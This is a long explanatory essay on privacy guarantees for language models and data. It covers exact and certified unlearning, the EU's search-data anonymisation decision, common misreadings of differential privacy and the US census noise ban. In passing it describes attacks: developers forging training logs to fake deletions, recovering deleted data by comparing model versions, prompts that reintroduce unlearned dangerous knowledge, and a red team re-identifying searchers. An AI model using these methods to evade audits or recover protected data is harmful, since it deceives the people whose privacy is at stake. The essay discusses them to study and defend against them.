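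### Three posts by Priya and five documents by other people

Suppose Priya, Maya's wife in the invented email thread, wrote three posts about her chemotherapy in a patients' forum, and a developer trained a language model on the forum and on the emails from Maya's company. Five of the company's documents also reveal Priya's illness: the three emails between Maya and Tom, Maya's request for leave "to look after my wife", and Tom's message telling someone else that "Maya's wife has cancer".

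Priya asks the developer to forget her. The developer puts the three posts in the forget set, discards the model and trains a new one from scratch on everything else. This is exact unlearning, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

The five other documents are still in the training data. Suppose the old model completed "Maya's wife has" with "cancer" 40% of the time, the new model does so 30% of the time, and a model trained on none of the eight documents would do so 1% of the time. The guarantee compares the new model with one trained without the three posts. Both would give the answer 30% of the time, so the guarantee holds, even though the new model can still reveal the illness.

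The same would happen with sharded training. If the five documents were in other shards, the developer would not even need to retrain the models that learned from them.

The developer has removed everything the model learned only from Priya's posts, such as the name of her drug and how she felt about the treatment. This is also a proper remedy if the developer used the posts without permission. But strangers can still learn about her cancer from the model, which is probably what Priya wanted to prevent when she asked for the deletion.

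### Can anyone check a deletion?

Priya also has to trust that the deletion took place. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a developer could fake it. A training step depends on the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. In the training log, the developer can replace each batch that contains one of Priya's posts with another batch that would have produced nearly the same step. The altered log contains none of her posts and still leads to the model the developer already has.

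Thudi and colleagues tested this forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, they could imitate a step with an error of about one in a million. An auditor has to tolerate small errors because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. The researchers conclude that neither a finished model nor its training log can prove that a developer deleted a record. A developer can only claim to have followed a certain procedure and let someone check.

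They also compare a model to a castle built from friends' Lego blocks. If two friends lent identical blocks and the one whose block is in the castle wants it back, the builder could give her the other friend's unused block and leave the castle alone. Similarly, if Tom's reply quotes Maya's email in full and Maya asks for her email to be deleted, a developer might argue that the model could have learned her words from Tom's reply.

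Thudi and colleagues call the definition behind approximate unlearning incorrect, since a developer could satisfy it without changing the model. Their objection applies to definitions that only require the model's parameters to be ones that retraining could have produced, but not to certified removal, which fixes the training procedure and compares the probabilities of all its possible results. A developer who does nothing satisfies certified removal only if the original training already gave a sufficiently strong DP guarantee. However, nobody can determine these probabilities from a single model, so even a certified method needs an audit, as Thudi and colleagues say.

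Other researchers have since tried to limit the threat. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery, although an adversary can still construct one. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer show cryptographically that a computation followed the rules without revealing the data. It also includes defences against two known forging methods.

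Even an honest deletion can expose the deleted data if someone still has the old model. Wu and Pang (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, extracted deleted data by comparing a language model before and after exact unlearning. The definition of exact unlearning concerns only the new model, so it doesn't rule this out. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't recall the old copies, and publishing the new version may help attackers find the deleted data.

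### Removing data and suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people use "unlearning" for two different goals. Removal takes data out of training, and suppression makes a model less likely to produce certain outputs, for example through further training or a filter. The paper argues that neither can replace the other.

Removing training data does not reliably prevent a model from producing a particular output. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse, but it can still draw Mickey Mouse because some people had published their own photographs of Disney characters under such licences. A text model can also produce a deleted phone number by chance, because it has learned the format from other numbers.

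Suppression does not remove anything from the training data, and it may require the company to keep the information. A filter that blocks statements about Priya's cancer has to contain some description of what to block, so the company must keep storing the fact she wanted deleted.

Which goal matters depends on the law and the complaint. If a developer used someone's data without consent, removal may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about that person from data used with consent. Removal may not help if the complaint is that the model reveals personal information. In US copyright law, a court may ask whether an output is "substantially similar" to a protected work, which no formula can decide. No unlearning method can distinguish a parody from a plain copy, though the parody may be legal where the copy is not. Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning can support some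 legal aims but doubt that it will ever achieve full compliance. They want judges and policymakers to treat it as an imperfect best effort.

A defender of exact unlearning can accept nearly all of this. The method returns the model to a state it could have been in if Priya had never posted, which is what withdrawing consent should achieve. User-level DP offers only an approximate version of this guarantee. The main problem is that the terms "unlearning" and "the right to be forgotten" suggest much more than withdrawing one person's contribution.

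### Deleted knowledge in the prompt

Even if a developer finds and removes every relevant document, a user can supply the knowledge again in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning* (2024). Suppose a developer removes everything about tigers but leaves information about cats, stripes and size. A user can explain in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers. The developer could also remove information about stripes, but the model would then be worse at answering questions about zebras.

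Shumailov and colleagues are concerned with dangerous knowledge, such as how to build a bomb. A model that has never seen the word "bomb" may still know enough chemistry to help someone who describes one. No unlearning method can fix this weakness, because even a model that never trained on the deleted data has it. They therefore conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and responses.

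They explicitly leave out unlearning for privacy, and their argument is weaker there. Someone who types Priya's phone number into a prompt already knows it, and a random number can't be inferred from other facts. But a diagnosis is easier to infer. Suppose a colleague writes in a prompt that Maya's wife goes to Northfield every third Thursday and asks what might be wrong. If the model has learned that Northfield is a cancer hospital, it can guess the answer without having been trained on any of the eight documents. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model infers someone's health from details in the prompt and what it learned about similar people.

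### Who compiles the forget set?

Certified removal uses the same inequality as DP but makes fewer comparisons. DP must hold for every possible privacy unit from the start, whereas an unlearning procedure can adapt to the forget set. A model trained with DP therefore satisfies certified removal without any correction, as Guo and colleagues point out. By this reasoning, if Google were asked to delete one of VaultGemma's training sequences, it could leave the model unchanged and still satisfy certified removal with an epsilon of 2. Bourtoule and colleagues would not accept this as unlearning, because DP makes the contribution of each example small, while forgetting requires it to be zero.

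Unlearning has a clear advantage over differential privacy (DP) when a request covers many records. Under group privacy, a record-level DP guarantee weakens with every extra record, whereas exact unlearning keeps epsilon at zero however large the forget set is. In the 100-category test by Koloskova and colleagues, a model trained with DP-SGD and group privacy never exceeded 20% accuracy, even at an epsilon of 50.

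Unlearning also doesn't require anyone to list every secret before training, a requirement that makes secret-level DP so hard to use. Instead, the person affected can say what to delete. But she gets no protection until she asks. She also has to know that the model trained on information about her, and Priya could hardly know about Tom's message.

Someone then has to turn her request into a list of training examples. Bogen and colleagues note that deletion laws often define the data by user account, but training data usually carry no record of which user they relate to. In their example of a request to delete photographs, the forget set might contain only pictures of the person alone, or also family photographs, or even pictures with the person in the background. Software that searches for a face or a name makes mistakes, and even a perfect search would not determine which pictures belong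 on the list.

For Priya's request, the developer could choose among at least three forget sets. The counts below ignore earlier emails quoted in replies:

| Forget set | Documents deleted | Documents left that state or imply her illness |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from Priya's account | 3 | 5 |
| Also every document that contains "Priya" | 5 | 3 |
| Also every document that a careful reader connects with her illness | 8 | 0, apart from indirect hints |

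Exact unlearning is possible for all three, with a proven epsilon of zero each time. The second search finds Maya's first email and Tom's reply, but misses the documents containing "the chemo", "my wife" and "Maya's wife". Near-duplicate filters would miss them too.

The third forget set comes closest to what Priya wants, but it includes Maya's request for leave and Tom's messages, which are also their data. Maya might want the company's assistant to remember her request. To compile this set, the developer would have to search the company's emails for references to Priya's cancer, and so would learn more about her illness than her three posts revealed.

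## How did European regulators choose whom to protect in search queries?

Someone who compiles a forget set has to decide whose information a text contains. In 2026, EU officials had to make a similar decision for everything people in Europe type into Google Search, and turn it into rules a program can follow.

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms, obliges Google to share search data with competing search engines, including chatbots that search the web. The data cover what people typed, which results they saw and what they clicked on. Google has had about 90% of the European market for over a decade. Its competitors can already answer common queries, so they mainly want the rare ones, which they seldom see. The article also requires Google to anonymise any personal data in these records. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission, which enforces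 the Act, adopted a decision that specifies how Google must do this.

### The person who searches and the people in the query

The decision protects the person who typed a query, not the people named in it. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives the example of someone searching for the footballer Kylian Mbappé. Google must hide who searched, but Mbappé's name can stay in the data. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher who advised the Commission, gives an example with less famous people in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. Alice searches for Bob's full name, and Camille's personal website is among the results. Nobody who sees the data should be able to tell that Alice made the search, but the data may contain information about Bob and Camille.

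The shared data therefore remain subject to the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Every search engine that receives them is responsible for handling the information about Bob and Camille lawfully. Desfontaines calls this unusual, because organisations generally anonymise data so that the GDPR no longer applies.

The Commission took this approach from draft guidelines it had written with the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. Anu Talus (2026), who chairs the Board, confirmed the approach in a letter about an earlier draft of the measures. She wrote that the GDPR covers everyone else in the data, including Google's users when other people search for them. So Google must hide that Priya was searching when she looks up her symptoms, but when Maya looks up Priya, it only has to hide Maya. Talus added that her comments were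 not a general endorsement, and that the same measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other cases.

A practical reason for leaving names in is that people constantly search for footballers, dentists and local politicians, and a search engine cannot learn from queries it does not receive. The trade publication PPC Land, which has summarised most of the decision's more than 300 pages, reports that Google's earlier method tried to remove all personal data from the text of queries. This is one reason the method discarded so much.

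### What each step treats as a secret

Google had offered competitors a dataset since March 2024. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text within 13 months. Together with a second threshold for search results, this removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries (counting each different text once) and between 30% and 40% of all searches. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the figures at more than 99% of unique queries and 42% of all searches. Any rule that requires more than one person to have typed the same whole query will remove most unique queries, because 80% to 90% of them come from just one person each. According to PPC Land, only one company took out a licence, and it acquired only a small sample.

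The Commission's procedure looks at the parts of a query instead. Google must apply it every day:

1. Remove account names, IP addresses, exact times and other details that could link one person's searches.
2. Split each query into words and into entities such as full names, addresses and phone numbers. Drop the query unless each part is on a list of permitted parts. A part joins the list for five years if more than 50 signed-in users in Europe have searched for it within 13 months.
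3. Drop the query if it is longer than 95% of the unique queries in its language. For English, the limit is between 50 and 75 characters.
4. Replace the user's location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people. If fewer than 1,000 signed-in users searched that day with the same region, type of device and language, give only the country. If the group is still too small, drop the query.
5. Link up to three searches in a row if the user clicked on a suggestion or extended the previous query, for example from "grand prix" to "grand prix attack".

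The fifth step restores some useful information. The other four each assume a different kind of secret:

| Step | What counts as a secret | What stays in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the links | The profile that many searches form together | Whatever a single search reveals |
| Dropping rare parts | Text that few people type, such as a password or an unknown person's full name | Private facts in common words |
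| Dropping long queries | Long passages, such as a letter someone pasted by mistake | Private facts in a few words |
| Requiring groups of 1,000 | Who searched, when few people share the same place, device and language | Unusual text from a member of a large group |

Cutting the links between a user's searches responds to a well-known failure. In 2006, the internet company AOL published search logs with code numbers instead of names. One user had searched for numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, a surname and a housing development, and together these searches identified the user. Under the Commission's procedure, each search appears alone or in a chain of at most three. Like record-level DP, this protects users much less if someone can link their searches again.

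The rule about rare parts removes passport numbers and package tracking numbers, along with many harmless typos. It also removes the full names of most private people, because a rare name can point to whoever typed it. This protects Priya too, but only by accident. If a local scandal leads 51 people to look up a waiter, his name joins the list for five years. In its *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute raised a related problem with the draft, that a short burst of searches can put personal data on the list if the software fails to recognise it. The institute also asked what justified the choice of 50 users and five years.

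### A private query in common words

Suppose Maya searches for "wife has cancer should i tell my boss". The query has 37 characters, and far more than 50 people have searched for each of its eight words, so it passes every test applied to the text, even if nobody else has ever typed this sentence. If enough people share Maya's region, device type and language, competitors receive the query with those details, the date and a record of what she clicked on. The query would also pass with "priya" in place of "wife", since Priya is a common first name.

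The privacy researcher Olejnik pointed out this gap in the draft. *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a commentary on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, notes that the final version still has it.

Another commentary on the same blog, *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026), defends the Commission's choice. Google's old filter might discard "best climbing gym Vienna 2026" because few people have typed exactly those words, even though the query identifies nobody. Many queries are unique simply because people can phrase things in so many ways.

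This answer works well if the reader is a stranger, who cannot tell which of thousands of people typed Maya's sentence. It is weaker if the reader is a former colleague of Maya's who now works for a competing search engine and already suspects something, because the region, the device and the question all fit her. The colleague could not be certain, since other people in the region also have a wife with cancer and a boss, but a good guess is enough to start a rumour. Desfontaines lists curious employees as one of the two main risks of the scheme.

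### Why the scheme has no epsilon

Desfontaines writes that the design was "not trying to provide formal guarantees that hold for any attacker", which differential privacy does provide, because such guarantees would have been largely incompatible with keeping the data useful.

If the privacy unit is one search and nobody else typed Maya's sentence, it can appear in the output only when her search is in the data. If Google passes it on, δ would therefore have to be 1, as with the word-level methods that preserve a text's length. Even if Google passed on only a random one in a hundred such queries, δ would have to be at least 0.01, which is far too high. A larger unit, such as all of a user's searches, would not help. But competitors need these rare queries, and about 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new to it.

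In May 2026, Google proposed a compromise in which a language model would replace each rare query with the most similar query that at least 30 people had typed. In one example from the decision, "bus from dundrum to red cow" becomes "dundrum to red cow", which omits the bus. The Commission calculated that, over 13 months, fewer than 10% of unique queries would keep their original wording. It rejected the proposal because competitors need the original wording to learn how people phrase their searches.

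The decision instead sets a standard for the risk that may remain after the technical steps. The risk is too high if an attacker can do any of the following:

- choose a particular person and, with significant probability, find some of their searches with high certainty
- choose a random search and, with significant probability, identify its author with high certainty
- identify a large number of users with high certainty and reasonably simple methods

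These criteria do not put numbers on "significant" or "high", so meeting them is a matter of judgement and not of proof.

Contracts and audits are supposed to deal with the remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment and delete it after 13 months. They may not combine it with other data or try to identify anyone. They may use it to improve their search engines, but not to train general-purpose language models. If they train any other model on the data, they must check that the model does not reproduce queries in a way that could expose users. Independent auditors examine each company before it gets access, again within six months, and then every year.

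Google objected that the law requires anonymisation before the data leave the company, and that a contract cannot make up for data that still identify people. It also doubted that anyone could reliably detect a breach. Talus accepted contracts as a supplement but wanted the Commission to make clear that they are not enough on their own. *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* treats the GDPR's standard of anonymity as the only one available, and finds it uncertain whether the decision meets that standard.

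A contract is weaker than a proof in that it depends on people keeping to it. But it can restrict who reads the data and for what purpose, which no choice of privacy unit can do.

### The two-hour attack

The Commission published its draft in April 2026, and Google tested it with a red team, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Sergei Vassilvitskii, a distinguished scientist at Google and a leading researcher on differential privacy, told Reuters in May that "our red team managed to re-identify users in less than two hours". The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* (2026) called the figure plausible given earlier research, but added that Google would prefer not to share its data at all.

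In its decision, as summarised by PPC Land, the Commission replied that Google's tests lasted at least two months and involved 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a great deal of computing power. The tests used a week of Irish searches and had none of the security controls that recipients must have. Google's team picked out the worst cases, and the Commission found that none of them met any of its three criteria for excessive risk. Desfontaines adds that Google largely failed to check whether its identifications were correct.

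Most of the Commission's answer is fair, but it does not refute Google's claim that it had identified some users. The Commission largely argues that a few identifications are acceptable, and the published draft did not specify how many. The Knight-Georgetown Institute complained in May that nobody could tell what the Commission meant by a "residual" level of risk. Google has not published its method, so outsiders cannot check the two-hour figure.

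The Commission also strengthened the scheme after the draft. It raised the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000, enlarged the regions, limited chains of searches to three and removed the web addresses behind advertisements. Desfontaines says his team made several of these changes because Google's experiments suggested that the risk was above the acceptable level. The two-hour figure from Google's red team applies to a version that the Commission has since replaced.

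The Commission also had two outside experts test whether someone could work out which searches came from the same person. In one test, a language model sorted searches into 30,000 possible sessions, and the experts read the five most sensitive. Many of the groupings were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly identified anyone. In another test, the experts tried to link searches on related topics within groups of 1,000 queries, and the success rate was as low as 10%. For unrelated topics, the rate was close to chance. But for very similar searches, it was about 50% in groups of 5,000. The experts' report gave this figure as 20% until Google found the mistake.

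Five sessions are a very small sample. Google also criticised the focus on English queries and on searches from the same day. Someone who is seriously ill may search for the illness in similar words for months, and linking works best on such searches.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Google stands to lose part of its advantage over competitors. According to the decision, Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation on the draft and confirmed paying several respondents to take part. The Commission was judging attacks on its own design, which Desfontaines had helped create as a paid adviser. He discloses this and says nobody paid him for his blog post, although the Commission checked it for accuracy. The Knight-Georgetown Institute therefore wanted neutral experts to keep testing the scheme. The Commission must evaluate the scheme within two years,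 and can reopen the case earlier if independent tests reveal new facts.

### After the decision

In late September 2026, Google appealed to the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, as Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports. It also asked for the order to be suspended, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes Google's objection to sharing "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". "Search history" is misleading, because the procedure separates each person's searches from one another. It is fair to ask whether the anonymisation is sufficient, and the court may have to decide.

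The decision gave Google until November 2026 to finish the dataset and until January 2027 to set its prices. As of early December, there seems to be no public confirmation that the dataset is ready and no published ruling on the suspension.

DuckDuckGo, a search engine that hopes to receive the data, complains that recipients face strict audits while no outside auditor checks Google's filters, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*. It worries that Google will remove too much, but removing too little would also be a problem. Google chooses the name-recognition software from publicly available tools and must report its choice to the Commission. Suppose Priya's surname is Lindqvist, and hardly anyone has searched for her. If the software recognises the full name in "priya lindqvist chemo", Google drops the query. If the software misses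 it, the procedure checks "priya" and "lindqvist" separately, finds both on the list, and lets the query through.

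## How are these guarantees misread, and what wording would prevent it?

Under the Commission's decision, search data can count as anonymised even if it contains people's names, because the anonymity covers only the person who typed each query. Someone who reads only the word "anonymised" cannot know this. Formal guarantees for language models are misread in a similar way. Most people skip the technical report and learn about a guarantee from a product page, a news article or a line in another paper, and these often leave out the privacy unit.

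### Epsilon without a unit

Even specialists omit the unit of privacy. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) mentions an image classifier with an epsilon of 8 and a language model with an epsilon of 2, but gives no unit for either. The omission doesn't affect the paper's argument, but a reader would naturally conclude that the language model protects people better. Ponomareva and colleagues found that most papers on synthetic text don't discuss the unit at all.

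Comparing published epsilons without checking what unit each one covers can make the weaker guarantee look stronger. Suppose one company trains a model with an epsilon of 2 for each sequence, and another trains one with an epsilon of 8 for each user. For someone whose writing fills 40 sequences, group privacy gives an epsilon of 80 in the first model, while the second model's epsilon is still 8. The second model therefore gives this person a much stronger guarantee, despite its larger published epsilon.

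The remedy is to always state epsilon with the unit of text it applies to. "Epsilon of at most 2 per 1,024-token sequence" is only slightly longer than "epsilon of 2".

### From one sequence to one person

Some press reports describe a privacy guarantee for records as if it covered people. Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling* describes differential privacy as a method that "limits how much information about any one person can be learned". That would be a fair description for a table with one row per person, but VaultGemma's guarantee covers single sequences, and one person's details can appear in many of them.

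The same article incorrectly states that Google added noise to the training data. Google added it to the sum of the clipped gradients and trained on the unchanged text. A reader who believes the article might think that names and addresses were scrambled before training.

*Masking Private Data in Training Sets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is more careful. It gives the sequence length and warns that the model can learn private information that appears repeatedly, such as a celebrity's leaked address. But this warning comes near the end. The subtitle describes VaultGemma as "redacting personal information", although DP-SGD doesn't redact anything. The article also defines DP as making it "impossible to tell the difference" between training with and without an example, but at an epsilon of 2, an adversary can still go from even odds to 88% confidence that the example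 was included.

Google's product page for *VaultGemma* correctly describes the guarantee as "sequence-level", but just above this it says that the model "Helps ensure privacy compliance". Privacy laws protect people, not sequences of 1,024 tokens. "Helps" makes this a modest claim, and DP may well be useful evidence in a legal assessment. But a hospital manager could easily take the sequence-level guarantee as proof of compliance.

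Google also advertises VaultGemma's small size as a way to train "custom models that are private by design". Suppose a hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma on its patients' notes with ordinary training. Google's guarantee still holds for the original training sequences, since further training that doesn't use those sequences cannot weaken it. But it doesn't cover the patients' notes, because the hospital fine-tuned on them without clipping gradients or adding noise. To protect the patients, the hospital would need to fine-tune with DP as well, and choose the unit of data that its own guarantee covers.

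### What people expect from differential privacy

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) surveyed 2,424 people for *"I need a better description"*. The respondents cared about the kinds of leak that DP can prevent, and were more willing to share information when such leaks were less likely. The researchers also showed people descriptions of DP modelled on those that companies and the media use. The wording affected which parties people expected DP to protect them from, and whether they were right depended on how the particular system worked.

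For *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of epsilon on 963 people. The best explanations used odds, giving the number of possible results out of 100 that would lead someone to a particular belief about a person if that person took part, and the number if they did not. These worked better than examples of noisy output or a standard description that left out epsilon. People who learned about epsilon were more willing to share their data than those who read the standard description, and their willingness fell as the protection got weaker.

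Both studies used hypothetical scenarios, and people may decide differently about their real data. The questions were also about information participants would contribute themselves. Neither study tested whether people understand that a guarantee for a sequence, or even for a user, does not cover what others write about them. A similar survey could show people a description of VaultGemma and ask whether its guarantee protects an address that appears on 20 websites.

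The finding about odds still suggests better wording for text models, for example: "If your address is in only one training sequence, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that we used this sequence could become at most 88% sure. If your address is in many sequences, they could become almost certain."

### Does DP make a model anonymous in law?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so the developer of an anonymous model would not have to answer people's requests to remove their data from it.

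The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Maya's email about the chemotherapy is therefore Priya's personal data as well as Maya's, although Priya didn't write it. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. It concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant probability that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model, and an insignificant probability that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. National authorities must judge this case by case. The Board lists DP among the measures they should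 consider, along with the selection of the training data and the results of tests against known attacks. It doesn't specify a sufficient epsilon or a privacy unit.

The legal test and the DP inequality differ in several ways:

| | Opinion 28/2024 | A record-level DP guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is protected | Everyone whose personal data the developer used | One training record |
| Several records about one person | All count | Weaker protection with each record |
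| What is limited | The likelihood of obtaining personal data | The change in likelihood due to one record |
| Who decides | An authority, from the evidence in each case | A proof, once someone has chosen the unit |

The third row is easy to overlook. If ten other emails reveal Priya's illness, the DP inequality for one email can hold even though the chance of learning about her illness is substantial.

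A strong user-level guarantee combined with thorough tests might plausibly satisfy the Board, at least for information that comes only from the user concerned. That conclusion would depend on the unit of protection, the tests and the nature of the data, so the words "trained with DP" are not enough to support it.

In September 2025, in a case about pseudonymised comments from shareholders and creditors, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. If a recipient has no realistic way to identify the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. This could help a company that shares a model with a few partners under contract. It would be much less help to a developer who lets everyone download a model, since some of those who download it will know people in the training data.

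Researchers' vocabulary adds to the confusion. Ponomareva and colleagues call DP a gold standard for formal statements about "data anonymization" and use "privacy guarantee" and "anonymization guarantee" interchangeably. By anonymization they mean anonymity relative to a chosen unit, while a lawyer means that nobody can realistically identify the people in the data. They also note that DP does not address consent, openness about how data are used, or limits on who can see the raw data. A developer could therefore break the law by collecting text without a legal basis and still train on it with a valid DP guarantee.

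For now, this misreading is more of a risk than a documented error. Google comes close to it when it refers to compliance, but it does not call VaultGemma anonymous.

### Unlearning and the right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives a person the right to have an organisation erase personal data "concerning him or her" under certain conditions, for example if the person withdraws the consent on which the organisation relied. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims.

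The word "concerning" covers much more than a user's account. When Priya asks for her data to be deleted, the law by default includes the five documents in which Maya and Tom reveal her illness. The developer may have good reasons to keep some of them, since they are also Maya's and Tom's data. Someone has to weigh those reasons and decide which documents to delete, and a proof of exact unlearning covers only what happens after that decision.

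The right also requires steps that unlearning one copy of a model does not accomplish. The developer must delete the stored text, and Article 19 requires it to inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

The law sometimes requires less than unlearning provides. If the model is anonymous, the developer can comply by deleting the stored text without changing the model.

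The Board's opinion suggests a more practical use for unlearning. Developers could voluntarily let people report that a model reproduces their data, then repeat the problem and look for a suitable unlearning technique. This starts from what the model reveals, which is what Priya would notice and complain about. As Bogen and colleagues argue, removing data and suppressing outputs are different goals, and people have already been documented confusing them when they discuss the law. It is not yet clear whether companies will present a narrow deletion as full compliance.

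A company could avoid the problem by describing what it did: "We deleted the three posts from your account and retrained the model without them. We did not search for what other people have written about you." Priya would then know what to ask for next.

### Two kinds of certificate

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applications, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must withstand attempts by outsiders to manipulate them, including tampering with the training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

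A mathematical certificate can provide evidence for one part of what Article 15 covers. Suppose a company proves that its software gives an application the same score no matter which words the applicant replaces with synonyms from a fixed list. Article 15 also covers problems that this certificate does not. An applicant could still hide a sentence in white letters on a white background, which adds words instead of replacing them. The software could also misread a scanned page, or favour certain applicants because someone had tampered with the training data.

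The word "certificate" has a second meaning in the Act. For some high-risk systems, an independent body examines the product and issues a certificate that it conforms to the law, valid for up to five years. A customer who reads that a model is "certified robust" might think it has such a certificate, when the researcher meant a proof about particular inputs and a particular perturbation set.

Cullen and colleagues warn that companies could place too much trust in robustness certificates, but they do not report a case of this happening. Article 13 of the Act already requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of robustness for which the developer tested it and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. To prevent the misreading, a developer could describe the perturbation set there, with an example of a change that falls outside it.

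### The American ban on noise

The largest recent dispute over DP concerns tables of people and businesses. On 4 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce banned "noise infusion" in everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) defines this as adding random values to data. The two agencies should protect confidentiality mainly by coarsening (publishing less detail, for example by rounding or giving ranges). They may withhold figures as a last resort.

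The order rules out differential privacy for every possible unit, without mentioning it. If a deterministic procedure gives different results for two neighbouring datasets, the result it always gives on one has probability zero on the other, so delta must be 1. A deterministic procedure can avoid this only by ignoring the data.

The department gives accuracy as its reason. It calls accurate and objective information "a primary objective" and says it is committed to balancing this with confidentiality. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that adding noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau also counts as noise swapping records between places, which it did in the censuses from 1990 to 2010, and publishing synthetic data.

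#### The objections

*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a blog post that many other researchers signed, predicts less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. Dwork and her cosigners consider the order politically motivated. They point to an explainer by the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the head of the White House budget office. The explainer complains that DP makes it impossible to find out an individual's citizenship status from the census. They note that federal law forbids the Bureau from publishing anything that identifies an individual's answers.

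They also show that coarsening can fail to hide what it is supposed to hide. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau never publishes a figure for a single business, only totals for two. With invented numbers of employees, the businesses look like this:

| | Brewery | Bottling company | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 12 | 5 | 17 |
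| South Bend | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Published total | 32 | 13 | |

These four totals are not enough to work out the individual figures. But North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company are publicly owned, and suppose the Bureau also publishes the total for publicly owned businesses, which is 20. Add this to North Bend's total and subtract the total for bottling:

17 + 20 − 13 = 24

The bottling companies cancel out and leave North Bend's brewery counted twice, so it has 12 employees. The other three figures follow by subtraction. Nobody checking the totals one at a time would have found the problem. With DP, the agency adds up the privacy losses of all its publications, so it knows how much they reveal together.

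Desfontaines, who also wrote the blog posts by "Ted", objects mainly to the claim about accuracy. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, he recalls that the Bureau gave up swapping because individual records turned out to be easy to reconstruct from the published tables. The Bureau then compared several replacements and chose DP because it kept the statistics most useful among the methods that prevented this attack. He concedes that the 2020 figures were less accurate than those of 2010. But the Bureau was also more open about the errors in the 2020 figures, which made them impossible to ignore.

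#### What has happened since

Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that the Bureau's leaders told statisticians at a conference in Boston on 2 August that they did not plan to discontinue any product. The change will take years, and the American Community Survey, a large yearly household survey, should comply fully by 2029. Some employment statistics will keep their noise for longer because the Bureau's agreements with about a dozen states require it. The Bureau plans to publish a trial dataset for the 2030 census in 2027.

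The first effects were delays. In early August, the Census Bureau (2026) had still not set a date for the survey's 2025 results. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of organisations that use the data, said in a September letter that the delay was a direct result of the order. The results, the survey's first under the new policy, came out on 29 October, according to the Census State Data Centers (2026). On 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it aimed to publish the survey's five-year results, which include the smallest areas, in January 2027.

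Hart reports that the Bureau may still use probabilistic rounding for certain products, though not for the 2030 census. In the usual version, rounding to multiples of five turns a count of 7 into 5 with probability 60% and into 10 with probability 40%, which keeps the average at 7. This does not restore DP. A count of 5 always stays at 5, but a count of 4 becomes 0 with probability 20%. A published 0 therefore rules out a true count of 5, so delta would have to be at least 0.2.

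#### A misreading or a different choice?

Much of the dispute is about priorities. Michael Hawes, who chaired the session in Boston, called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Hart adds that the Bureau's staff had long presented the choice of epsilon as a technical matter when it was a decision about how much risk is acceptable. This is a fair criticism of how the Bureau introduced DP. A government can reasonably want more accurate statistics than its predecessor did. Even the explainer's complaint about citizenship reflects a correct understanding of the guarantee, because DP is meant to prevent readers from learning one person's answer.

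But the department has not openly chosen less confidentiality. The order leaves the confidentiality laws in force, and the Bureau's leaders said in Boston that their interpretation of those laws has not changed. If the agencies must maintain the same confidentiality with fewer tools, they have to give up something else. The leaders admitted that this will probably be some detail about small places and small groups. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that many data experts expect the same.

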